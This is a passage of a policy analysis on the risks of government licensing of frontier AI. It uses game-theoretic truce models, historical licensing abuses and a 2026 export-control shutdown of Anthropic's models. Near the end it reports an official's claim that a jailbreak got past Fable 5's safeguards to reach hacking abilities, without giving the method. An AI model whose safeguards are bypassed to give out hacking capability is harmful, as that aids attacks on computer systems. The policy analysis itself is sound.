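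McCubbins and colleagues conclude that Congress has to constrain an agency before it acts, by deciding who must prove what, who may take part and what the agency must put in writing. In 1977, for example, Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep a fuller written record for new air pollution rules and to state its reasons more clearly. Procedure can also spare Congress from monitoring the agency itself. If an agency must work in the open, the people it affects will notice a breach and complain, which McCubbins and colleagues call a fire alarm. If a licensor had to publish the date and reason for every request for more information, Larkfield could show that the agency had stopped the clock four times over trivial questions. But the complaint would achieve little unless somebody could act on it. In the example with the scale, Congress cannot, so the complaint would have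 to go to a judge.

Procedure does not always help the people Congress intended it to help. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined how the government handled public comments on a reform of Medicare's payments to doctors. Officials responded more to the doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was supposed to benefit, although the theory predicts the opposite. An open comment process for AI safety tests might similarly favour the developers with the most to lose, even if Congress had created it for the public.

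Officials can protect a policy from their successors without help from Congress. Feinstein and Nou found in *Strategic Subdelegation* that political appointees are more willing to delegate authority to civil servants who share their views, particularly in the last months before the other party takes over. A departing AI regulator could give career staff the power to revise safety tests, which might restrain a vindictive successor but might equally entrench a policy that voters had just rejected.

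### A truce between parties

Moe thought uncertainty about elections makes winners protect their agencies from the threat of losing power. De Figueiredo pointed out that it can also make their opponents show restraint. In his model, chance decides which of two groups holds power in each period. The group in power runs its own programme and chooses whether to scrap the other's. Both groups tolerate each other's programmes until one breaks the truce, after which neither ever does again. De Figueiredo found that the truce is easiest to sustain when the groups have equal chances of winning, because a group that nearly always wins has little to fear from retaliation.

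An illustration with invented numbers shows how the same reasoning applies to a licence. Suppose the party in office can misuse its licensing power by delaying licences for companies that support its rival. In each term it does this, it gains g and its rival loses L. In every later term, the rival holds office with probability q. Each party values the next term at a fraction d of the present one, the term after that at d², and so on. Neither party misuses the power at first, but once either does, both will misuse it whenever they are in office.

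If everyone behaves, each party gets 0. A party that breaks the truce gains g at once. In each later term it has a 1 − q chance of gaining g again and a q chance of losing L. Adding up all the later terms gives a factor of d/(1 − d), so the party keeps to the truce if

g + [d/(1 − d)] × [(1 − q)g − qL] ≤ 0

Let g be 1, L be 2 and d be 0.8, which makes the factor 4. If the rival has an even chance of winning each election, the sum is

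1 + 4 × (0.5 − 1) = −1

and the party does better to leave the licence alone. If the rival wins only one election in five, the sum is

1 + 4 × (0.8 − 0.4) = +2.6

and misuse pays. The weaker party would still like a truce, since from its side the rival wins four elections in five, but it cannot keep one by itself.

With these numbers, both parties hold back only if each has between a 42% and a 58% chance of winning. American presidential elections may well fall in that range, since the White House changed parties in 2016, 2020 and 2024. But if d falls to 0.5, no election odds will make both parties hold back. A second-term president, who cannot run again, may care that little about what happens to his party after he leaves.

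L could also be smaller than the example assumes, because the direct victims are AI companies, and a party may not much mind if its opponents mistreat a company that its own voters dislike. If misuse harms the rival only as much as it benefits the holder, the truce fails even when the parties are evenly matched. The truce also depends on each side recognising a breach. A rival may not retaliate against a hostile delay if it looks like technical caution, and could abandon the truce for good over an honest delay that it mistakes for an attack.

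Misuse might also change the odds of winning. Suppose a president can use licensing to reserve the best models for his own side's campaigns, and this cuts the rival's chances in later elections from 50% to 20%. The party in office then compares good behaviour with the second sum, +2.6, and breaks the truce even though the contest started out even. Parties are therefore less likely to restrain themselves when they control a technology that can help win elections than when they control, say, trucking licences.

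De Figueiredo also considered a system like the American one, in which a group must control several institutions to change policy. A truce is harder to sustain there, because the stronger group's policies stay in place even when control is divided. It is still easiest to sustain when both groups are equally likely to win power.

### Who bothers to tie the next holder's hands

When groups in the model can also insulate their programmes at some sacrifice, both do so if the sacrifice is small and neither does if it is very large. In between, only the group that expects to lose insulates its programmes. De Figueiredo's examples are tariffs and radio.

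Republicans controlled both the House and the Senate in 18 of the 30 Congresses between 1871 and 1931, and Democrats in only five. With one party so dominant, the parties reached no truce on tariffs, which mostly rose under Republicans and fell under Democrats. In 1934 the Democrats, who had seen earlier cuts undone, tried to make new ones last by moving control of tariffs from Congress to the president.

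Radio is a closer parallel to AI because Congress was creating a licence. By the mid-1920s stations were interfering with one another, and broadcasters, listeners and religious groups all wanted the government to step in. The Radio Act of 1927 set up the Federal Radio Commission and told it to serve the public interest, with few other constraints. Individual commissioners had authority over licences in their own regions. This arrangement was quick, but it made it easier for a future rival to influence the agency through appointments. De Figueiredo argues that the law's supporters saw no reason to limit the commission's power because they had no serious opponents and did not expect any.

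These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, and the radio law has another plausible explanation. The Supreme Court said in 1943 that Congress had been regulating a "new and dynamic" field, which suggests that legislators wrote a loose standard because they did not know enough to write a tight one. Congress is in much the same position with AI. Still, if de Figueiredo is right, the best time to write a narrow licensing law is when neither party is confident of winning the next few elections, because sponsors who expect to stay in power have less reason to accept limits that would bind them first.

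Frequent changes of government can also weaken an agency's staff. In *Quitting in Protest* (2020), Charles Cameron and John de Figueiredo modelled civil servants who care about policy and can resign. In their model, when power alternates between presidents with extreme and opposite views, the moderates leave, and the agency is left with zealots and people who do little work. An AI regulator could therefore lose the testers who know whether a model is dangerous, even while the parties nominally observed a truce.

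### A small risk in every term

Even a fairly low risk of misuse adds up over the life of a statute. Suppose, again with an invented number, that the chance of serious misuse is 20% in any presidential term. The chance that at least one of five terms brings some is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

If the power lapses after two terms, the figure is

1 − 0.8² = 36%

The second figure assumes that Congress lets the power lapse. If there is an even chance that it renews the power for the other three terms, the total risk rises to about 52%. If Congress renewed the power routinely, a sunset clause would barely reduce the risk.

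Both calculations assume that misuse in one term doesn't affect the chance of misuse in the next, which is doubtful. One president's example might encourage the next, and in the truce game a single breach leads to retaliation in every later term. If misuse comes in streaks but still averages 20% a term, the chance that it never happens is higher than calculated, but once it starts it is likely to continue. A lapse ends the benefits of a licence along with the risks, so someone who fears a catastrophic model in the third term would not see the drop from 67% to 36% as purely a gain.

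### Whether written limits bind

All of this assumes that a president obeys the statute, or at least faces some consequence for disobeying it. In *The Federalist* No. 48 (1788), Madison argued from the experience of the states that written limits on power, which he called "parchment barriers", were not enough. Pennsylvania's legislature, for example, had repeatedly violated the state's constitution. His remedy, in No. 51, was to give the officials in each branch the means and the motive to resist the others.

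Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) gives a good explanation of how written limits could still help. It considers a ruler who needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens. He can rob one group and share the proceeds with the other, and the victims cannot remove him alone. Both groups would be safer if each always defended the other, but they would first have to agree on what counts as an abuse. A constitution can provide that agreement by setting limits that everybody can see. The ruler then respects the limits because he expects the groups to act together if he breaks them.

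On this account, the wording of a licensing law matters even if no judge ever enforces it. If the law gives the agency ninety days to decide and forbids it to pause the count, every developer can see when the agency has missed the deadline. Larkfield's rivals might still keep quiet and take its customers, but they would know that they could be next. If the law instead uses a vague standard such as "unreasonable risk", they can convince themselves that Larkfield's model probably was unreasonably risky.

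In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that statutes and courts do little to restrain a modern president, especially in a crisis, when Congress delegates broadly and judges defer. They think the real check is political, because a president needs public confidence to get anything done and so has reason to show good faith, for instance by appointing members of the other party. *Blank Checks, Insufficient Balances* (Ferejohn and Hills 2012) describes a growing number of scholars who doubt that anything can shift the balance of power back towards Congress, many of whom also think presidents ought to have broad powers.

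A political check suits large, visible abuses. It seems less useful in licensing, where the likely abuse is a ten-week delay to one company's product for a reason that sounds technical. Few voters would hear of the delay, and fewer would change their vote over it. The check gives the least protection to companies the public already dislikes. But Posner and Vermeule's account does fit emergency powers, where the pressure to act is strong and a court may not rule for months.

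*How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), by Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg, provides the broadest evidence on whether constitutional text affects what governments do. It compares the rights in national constitutions with how governments behaved. Including rights that people exercise as individuals, such as free speech, made little difference on average. Rights that people exercise through organisations, such as the freedom to form unions or political parties and the freedom of religion, tended to be better respected where the constitution included them. Chilton and Versteeg argue that this is because a union or a church has the members, money and motive to defend its own right, while a lone speaker usually does not.

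Countries that adopt a right may differ from others in ways that no comparison can fully account for, and the study covers constitutional rights, not statutory limits on a regulator. But its explanation applies fairly well to those limits too. A frontier developer is a rich organisation with plenty of lawyers, so it could use a right to sue over a late decision. The users whose answers change when an agency pressures a developer are scattered, and most would never find out. However, a developer that sues will still need the same agency's approval for its next model. In June 2026, Legion Legaltech sued while Anthropic negotiated. If the law lets them sue, business customers may defend a limit on the licensor more reliably than developers, because they have lawyers and do not need a licence.

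## What happened to comparable powers

Officials have held powers like this before, and their record is a partial test of theories about truces and written limits. For each power, the relevant questions are what purpose the legislature granted it for, how much discretion it gave, who later used it and for what, and what stopped them.

### Press licensing in England

Charles II returned from exile in 1660 after a civil war and eleven years without a king, and his secretary of state told the House of Commons that a free press had helped cause the rebellion. Parliament passed the Licensing Act in 1662. *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008) describes how the Act joined censorship to the business interests of the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers. Nobody could print a book until a licenser had approved it and the company had entered it in its register.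 The Act prohibited "offensive" books as well as seditious and heretical ones, without defining "offensive".

The guild used this to its advantage. In April 1695 the House of Commons listed eighteen objections to renewing the Act, most of them about trade. The guild could hold up harmless books, or register other people's work in its own members' names. It controlled the printing of most classical authors, so scholars paid extravagant prices for bad editions. The Act set no fee for a licence, and the Commons said that licensers had practised "great Oppression" as a result. Imported books had to wait at the customs house for an inspection with no deadline, while the importer went broke and wet books rotted.

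One objection was about successors. Parliament had revived the Act in 1685, the year that Charles's Catholic brother James II took the throne. If James had not lost it three years later, the Commons argued, books against Catholicism would have counted as offensive. (The printed record has a stray "not" in this sentence, but the sense is clear.)

The Act ended because it had an expiry date. It originally ran for two years, and Parliament had to keep renewing it. According to an EBSCO reference article, members heard more complaints at each of the last renewals. In 1695 the Commons left it out of a bill that continued other expiring laws. The Lords put it back, the Commons sent their objections, and the Lords gave way the next day.

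An earlier lapse, in 1679, had achieved less. Within a year Charles issued a proclamation suppressing all unlicensed newsbooks, using royal authority to do part of what the statute had done.

Historians disagree about how much the Commons cared about liberty in 1695. Deazley thinks free speech had little to do with it, and traces many of the objections to the philosopher John Locke, who was angry about the price and quality of books. *Habermas and the English Public Sphere Reconsidered* argues that the press freedom that followed was no accident. Both could be right, because the guild's greed gave opponents of censorship allies who mainly wanted cheaper books. Without that greed, the Act might have lasted longer.

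### Broadcast licences and the Nixon White House

Radio licensing began as a way to stop stations from interfering with each other, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) inherited the loose "public interest" standard of the 1927 law. By the 1970s a station had to renew its licence every three years, and anyone could apply to take its place.

On 15 September 1972 President Nixon said in a taped White House conversation that the *Washington Post*, which was investigating the Watergate break-in, would have "damnable, damnable problems" because its television licences were coming up for renewal. Around the new year, four groups challenged the licences of the company's stations in Jacksonville and Miami. Some of the challengers had ties to Nixon. Katharine Graham, the *Post*'s publisher, wrote in her memoir *Personal History* (1997) that the company's share price fell by almost half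 and that the legal defence cost over $1 million.

The tape is good evidence of what Nixon wanted, but the evidence that his aides organised the challenges is weaker. Frank Stanton, a former president of CBS, recalled in an oral history that Attorney General John Mitchell had got local people to apply. But Stanton also said one of the challenges was in Hartford, where the *Post* owned no station until 1974, so his memory is not fully reliable.

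The *Post* kept both licences, and Nixon resigned in August 1974. The uncertainty and legal bills hurt the company even though the FCC did not refuse either renewal.

In 1996 Congress barred the FCC from comparing a station with rival applicants when deciding whether to renew its licence. The FCC must renew the licence if the station has served the public interest and committed no serious violations. Licences now last eight years.

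### The FCC in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the comedian Jimmy Kimmel commented on his ABC show about the killing of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist. In its legal complaint, ABC (2026) quotes Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, as warning of "additional work for the FCC" if companies did nothing about Kimmel. ABC suspended the show for several days.

On 27 April 2026 President Trump called for Kimmel's dismissal over a joke about the first lady. The next day FCC staff ordered eight ABC-owned stations to apply for renewal within thirty days, although none of their licences was due before 2028. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the FCC that the agency had not demanded an early renewal in more than fifty years.

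Government lawyers gave an ordinary explanation in the FCC's *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026). They said the agency had spent a year investigating whether the diversity policies of Disney, ABC's parent company, unlawfully discriminated, and that Disney's answers had been inadequate. They also said that a longstanding rule let the FCC call for early renewals to help an investigation, and that the stations could keep broadcasting in the meantime.

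Judge Loren AliKhan did not find this credible, according to Laughing Place's *Judge Blocks FCC's Early Review of ABC Station Licenses*. On 25 November she barred the FCC from continuing the early renewals while the case proceeds. She had unusually good evidence of motive, since Trump had publicly called 11 times in two years for ABC to lose its licences, as IBTimes UK's *Former Prosecutor Praises ABC for Choosing To 'Fight Back'* (2026) reports. She would have had much less evidence if he had been more discreet. Her ruling is preliminary, and Carr says the FCC will appeal.

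The order had already partly worked. AliKhan found that the threat had affected ABC's decisions to livestream a speech by Trump in July and to put Kimmel's interview with a political candidate on YouTube instead of television. She declined to stop the FCC from using other threats against the network. Carr said afterwards that the agency was moving on "dozens of different fronts" against broadcasters, according to TV Technology's *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Striking Down ABC License Review*.

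The injunction came 99 days after ABC sued and 211 days after the order. ABC could keep broadcasting in the meantime because it already had its licences. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, would have nothing to sell while it waited for a first licence. If its model would earn $100 million a week, a 99-day wait would cost it about $1.4 billion.

The case might also have stalled before any court reviewed the order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026), the FCC argued that only the courts of appeals may review its orders. But in July, in another case, the D.C. Circuit (2026) held that it could not hear a challenge to an order by FCC staff until the full commission had reviewed the order. If AliKhan had accepted the FCC's argument, the commissioners could have prevented judges from reviewing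 the staff's order by not reviewing it themselves, unless a court took the exceptional step of forcing them to act.

Activists on both sides have tried to use licences against stations they dislike. In January 2025 the outgoing Democratic chairwoman dismissed complaints about the political coverage of ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox stations. Carr took over days later and revived the complaints about ABC, CBS and NBC. The group that complained about Fox has asked the D.C. Circuit to order the full commission to review the dismissal of its complaint, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Tells FCC To Respond In Fox Philly License Case*.

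The FCC has also gained concessions unrelated to radio interference when reviewing mergers. In July 2025 it approved Skydance's takeover of Paramount, which owns CBS, after Skydance promised to run no diversity programmes and to appoint an ombudsman for complaints of bias.

### Emergency economic powers

Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in 1977 to restrain presidents. Presidents had been using the Trading with the Enemy Act, under which Roosevelt closed the banks, in emergencies that nobody had ended. The new Act let a president block or regulate foreign transactions only after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A House committee wrote at the time that emergencies are "by their nature rare and brief".

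President Carter first used the Act against Iran during the hostage crisis of 1979, and every president since has renewed that emergency. The Congressional Research Service counted 69 emergencies under the Act by January 2024, of which 39 were still in force. The standard did little to limit presidents because they decide what counts as a threat, and judges have rarely questioned those decisions. Still, most emergencies led to sanctions on foreign governments, terrorists or traffickers, which is roughly what Congress intended.

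In 2025 President Trump became the first president to use the Act for tariffs, citing first fentanyl and migration, then trade deficits. In July he put an extra 40% tariff on many Brazilian goods, partly because Brazil was prosecuting its former president, Trump's ally Jair Bolsonaro. Federal law lets members of Congress force a vote on ending an emergency after a set number of calendar days. In March, House Republicans had passed a rule that, for Trump's February emergencies, the remaining days of that year's session did not count as calendar days.

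Importers sued, but the tariffs stayed in force for about a year, until the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the Act does not authorise them. By then the government had collected well over $100 billion. On the day of the ruling Trump announced a new tariff under a different law.

Courts acted much faster in an earlier case. In 1988 Congress barred presidents from using the Act to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. When Trump tried to ban the video app TikTok in 2020, a federal judge relied partly on that exclusion to block the ban on new downloads hours before it took effect. The exclusion probably helped, but it may not explain the whole difference, because judges are also quicker to block an order that could ruin a business than one that takes money the government can refund.

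### Nuclear licensing

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and licensing reactors. The commission had to ensure "adequate protection" of the public, and it decided what was adequate. In 1971 a federal appeals court said that the commission's narrow reading of a new environmental law made "a mockery" of the law. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of the commission's own experts doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as the commission assumed.

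The Atomic Energy Commission looks like a case of industry capture, but it would probably fail Carpenter and Moss's strict test for capture, because Congress itself had told the commission to promote the nuclear industry. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had no duty to promote reactors.

Supporters of nuclear power then complained for decades that the new commission was too cautious. In May 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the commission to decide on new reactors within eighteen months and to reconsider its radiation standards. He said it had guarded against remote risks while ignoring the drawbacks of having less nuclear power. The next month he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause.

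The commission was slow, and a deadline can protect applicants. But if a president can push a safety licensor towards approval, he could also push an AI regulator to approve a friendly company's dangerous model. Most warnings about AI licensing concern refusals, which give the applicant a reason to sue, but no applicant will challenge a licence that was granted too easily.

There is no well-known case of either commission withholding a reactor licence to punish a critic. But the Atomic Energy Commission did misuse its power over security clearances. In 1954 it revoked the clearance of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The energy secretary annulled that decision in 2022, 55 years after he died.

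### Registration in China

China's 2023 rules on generative AI already required services to uphold "core socialist values", so the government had announced its political aim from the start. Loesel instead presents China's AI rules as a light registration requirement that officials later turned into political control. The procedure does seem to have changed, as filing information with the regulator came to mean waiting for its approval.

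Under a technical standard that a government committee issued in February 2024, a developer prepares at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 acceptable questions on sensitive subjects. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. A standard this precise can still enforce censorship, so the vagueness that opponents of licensing in the United States worry about is not the only danger. Precision limits what an official can do beyond the rule, but it helps little if the rule itself is bad.

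The regulator approves many models, and had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. It also softened the 2023 rules after companies and scholars objected to a draft. Because it publishes approvals but not refusals, outsiders can't tell how many developers gave up or changed their models to win approval. No independent court or opposition party restrains the regulator, and the main limit on it appears to be the government's wish for a strong AI industry.

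### Aircraft and drugs

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must issue a certificate for an aircraft design once it finds that the design meets its published standards. Lawyers call this a shall-issue rule. In more than sixty years, no president is known to have withheld a certificate to punish an American manufacturer. One reason may be that foreign regulators rely on American certificates and would trust them less if politics decided who got one.

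The FAA's worst failure came from its closeness to industry. It let Boeing employees do much of the checking on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee later found the FAA's oversight grossly insufficient.

Aircraft safety certification may also be becoming more political. In January 2026 Trump threatened to use it as leverage in a trade dispute by decertifying aircraft built in Canada, because Canada had not yet approved several models of Gulfstream, an American business jet.

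Drug approval has a similar history. In 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had sixty days to object, but its reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly told Merrell that the application was incomplete, which restarted the sixty-day count each time. Merrell withdrew in 1962, after doctors in other countries had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. A corrupt licensor could use the same tactic to hold up Larkfield, but a law that forbade any pause in the count would have made Kelsey's job much harder.

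In 2020 Trump accused FDA officials of delaying Covid vaccines until after the election. The agency still published a standard requiring about two months of safety data, and it authorised the first vaccine in December. The manufacturers had publicly promised not to seek approval early. They needed people to trust the vaccines, so they had little reason to want the White House to push for early approval.

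The FDA did not always withstand political pressure. In 2011 its commissioner concluded that girls of any age could safely buy a morning-after pill without a prescription, but the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled her. In 2013 a federal judge called Sebelius's decision "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent". He could say so because the commissioner had put her conclusion on the public record. Without that record, Sebelius's reasons might have passed for caution.

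Since 2025 the FDA has offered some companies a review in one or two months instead of the usual ten or so. Its criteria include lower prices and moving production to the United States. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk received this faster review as they agreed on price cuts with the White House. Opponents of AI licensing predict similar deals, in which a company gets a faster review by agreeing to something unrelated to safety. The FDA's criteria are public and patients may benefit, but a company that declines such a deal still waits longer.

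### The end of the Civil Aeronautics Board

In 1938, to prevent ruinous competition, Congress let the Civil Aeronautics Board decide which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. The Board used another loose standard, "public convenience and necessity". As Stigler pointed out, the established airlines benefited most.

Politicians benefited as well. In 1973 the chairman of American Airlines, George Spater, admitted that it had illegally given $55,000 to Nixon's re-election campaign. Nixon's personal lawyer, who also did legal work for American's competitor United, had asked for the money while American was seeking approval for a merger. Spater said that companies gave much of their political money out of fear of what would happen if they refused. This is better evidence of rent extraction than McChesney's figures on car dealers, because the payer explained his motive. The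 board rejected the merger, so American does not seem to have bought a favour.

Senate hearings in 1975 drew attention to airlines that flew only within California or Texas, where the Civil Aeronautics Board had no authority. These airlines charged roughly half as much as regulated airlines for similar distances. Alfred Kahn, an economist who became the board's chairman in 1977, wanted to give up most of its power. In 1978 Congress passed a law that removed the board's powers in stages and closed it at the end of 1984.

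Airline deregulation shows that a licensing power can end even when much of the industry wants to keep it. But the reformers could point to cheaper flights outside the federal licensing system, and a national AI licence would leave no unlicensed American market for comparison. They also risked less by being wrong about fares than a legislator would by being wrong about a dangerous model. Congress kept the safety certification of aircraft.

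### Reading the cases together

| Power | Granted for | Discretion | Later use | What ended or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English press licences, 1662–1695 | Preventing sedition | Wide: "offensive" books | Guild's monopoly; licensers' fees | Expiry date; complaints from the book trade |
| US broadcast licences | Preventing interference | Wide: "public interest" | Pressure on the *Post* and ABC | Nixon's resignation; preliminary injunction in 2026 |
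| Emergency economic powers, from 1977 | Foreign threats | Wide: president declares the emergency | Long-running sanctions; tariffs | Supreme Court, after about a year |
| US nuclear licences | Reactor safety | Wide: "adequate protection" | Promoting the industry; later, pressure to approve faster | Split of the agency in 1974; the 2025 order still stands |
| Chinese AI registration | Security and political control | Detailed tests, final say with officials | Approval before release | Government's wish for a strong industry |
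| US aircraft certificates | Safety | Narrow: shall-issue rule | Reliance on Boeing's own checks; threat against Canada | Crashes and a congressional inquiry |
| US drug approval | Safety and effectiveness | Moderate: listed grounds for refusal | Mostly as intended; the morning-after pill; faster reviews alongside price deals | Staff, public records and a court |
| US airline routes, 1938–1984 | Preventing ruinous competition | Wide: "public convenience and necessity" | Protecting established airlines | Deregulation law of 1978 |

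The cases cannot show how often a licensing power goes wrong. They are here because they are well known, and most became well known because something went wrong. American governments license thousands of activities, from flying a plane to running a bank, and historians have little reason to write about a licence granted on time. Abuse can also go unrecorded, since a company that quietly gives an official what he wants has no reason to tell anyone. Spater confessed only because investigators were already looking into Nixon's campaign money.

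The cases show that officials have abused such powers even in a country with courts and elections. But not every licensor becomes a political weapon, since the FAA and the FDA made decisions for decades with little sign of such abuse.

Eight cases are too few to show whether the difference comes from the wording of the standards or from what is being regulated. The worst American cases involve loose standards, and the best involve standards tied to technical evidence. But the products differ too, and a president gains far more from controlling the news than from controlling the design of a wing. A frontier model resembles both a drug and a television station, because it can be tested for physical dangers and its output on politics reaches millions of people.

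Comparing the same agency at different times is more informative, because the statute stays roughly the same. The FCC had nearly the same renewal law in 2015 as in 2026, but used it very differently. The law evidently allowed the abuse without making it inevitable, and much depended on who held office. The first ten years under a licensing bill may therefore not show how later office-holders would use it. The FCC went five decades without demanding an early renewal, although the rule allowed it to do so under every chairman in that period.

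## What United States officials did with existing powers in 2026

Federal officials had no licensing statute for AI models in 2026, unlike the FCC, which misused the one it had. Yet that summer they decided when two companies could release their most capable models. They used export-control law against Anthropic and relied on a request to OpenAI.

### A voluntary framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He had pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The final order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security sixty days to develop a classified test of how well AI models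 can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which test results made a model a "covered frontier model".

The three departments also had to design a voluntary framework. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, let the government examine it for up to thirty days before "trusted partners" got early access, and help officials choose those partners. The order sets no limit on how long the public might wait after the partners get the model.

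The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing gave developers little protection. Another section preserves agencies' existing legal authority, and the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue under it if officials disregarded the disclaimer.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June.

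A letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either of two Anthropic models. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly ninety minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

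Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Mythos 5 to be used by certain trusted partners and by Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom his first letter had barred from using it. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place (quoted in Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

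The government had its own reason to settle quickly because, as Rozenshtein pointed out, a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the ban did lasting damage to trust abroad. They note that the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open model the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. Z.ai must have trained that model well before 12 June, so the order could have prompted the advertising but not the model itself. Still, a government that wants foreigners to buy American AI undermines that goal by cutting off access, and this may have restrained officials more than the law did.

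### From a letter to a shutdown

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this by publishing a list of controlled items. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, which is sent privately to a single company and can require a licence for items that are not on the list.

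BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. BIS had not previously sent one that covered every foreigner in the world.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions Lutnick cited. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows such a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the statute as codified authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

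Neither provision fits the whole order well. The military-intelligence rule permits a fast, private letter but concerns only certain countries. The provision on emerging technologies has no such limit, but its section requires a slower procedure. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the section requires.

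S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said at a hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter did not require one. He may be right about the military-intelligence rule, but his answer does not clearly settle the question about emerging technologies.

The order applied inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. The law treats a company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Suppose an Indian engineer on a temporary work visa opens the weights file at Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, in San Francisco. If the weights are controlled technology, Larkfield has exported them to India. It would not be an export if a colleague with a green card opened the same file.

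### Whether using a model is an export

The engineer's case is fairly easy, because someone with the weights and enough computing power can run the whole model. The hard case is a customer in Toronto who types a question and gets back 300 words from a server in Virginia.

Lawyers doubt that this counts as an export, partly because of BIS's past statements. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on the BIS website. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked that power.

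The government could reply that access does leak the technology through distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese developers do this. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule doesn't cover that version. If laborious reconstruction doesn't turn an ordinary program into controlled technology, distillation probably doesn't turn a chatbot into controlled technology either.

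The government could argue more plausibly that some of the models' answers are themselves controlled exports. Rozenshtein suggests that a single answer might be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use something the regulations already cover, such as software for cyberattacks. Sending working attack code to someone in Toronto would clearly export it. But this argument would justify blocking only dangerous answers, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole without identifying any controlled item they would help somebody build.

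On these arguments, the order probably exceeded legal authority as applied to ordinary customers, but perhaps not as applied to foreign employees with access to the weights. Mayer Brown does see a factual basis in the public record for concern about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported abilities. It also notes that BIS could have published a temporary control describing the technical features that concerned it. Every developer would then have known what was restricted.

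### The lawsuit

Legion Legaltech, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claim that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that the model was informational material, which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency economic powers.

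A week later, Lutnick had withdrawn the controls, so there was no order left to strike down. How the suit formally ended is unclear, and no judge appears to have ruled on the export theory. Federal courts usually dismiss a case as moot once they have nothing to undo, but they make an exception when the defendant could easily resume the conduct. Legion could have invoked that exception because Lutnick did not concede that the controls were unlawful.

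Commerce can send a letter, get the changes it wants, and withdraw the letter before a judge decides whether it was legal. Commerce can then use the same legal theory with the next company, including under later office-holders.

### A serious flaw or a minor one

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, published the administration's account on 13 June. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards, that gave access to the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Amodei refused, so they "reluctantly" imposed the export control and would lift it once Anthropic fixed the flaw, Sacks said, according to Tom's Hardware.

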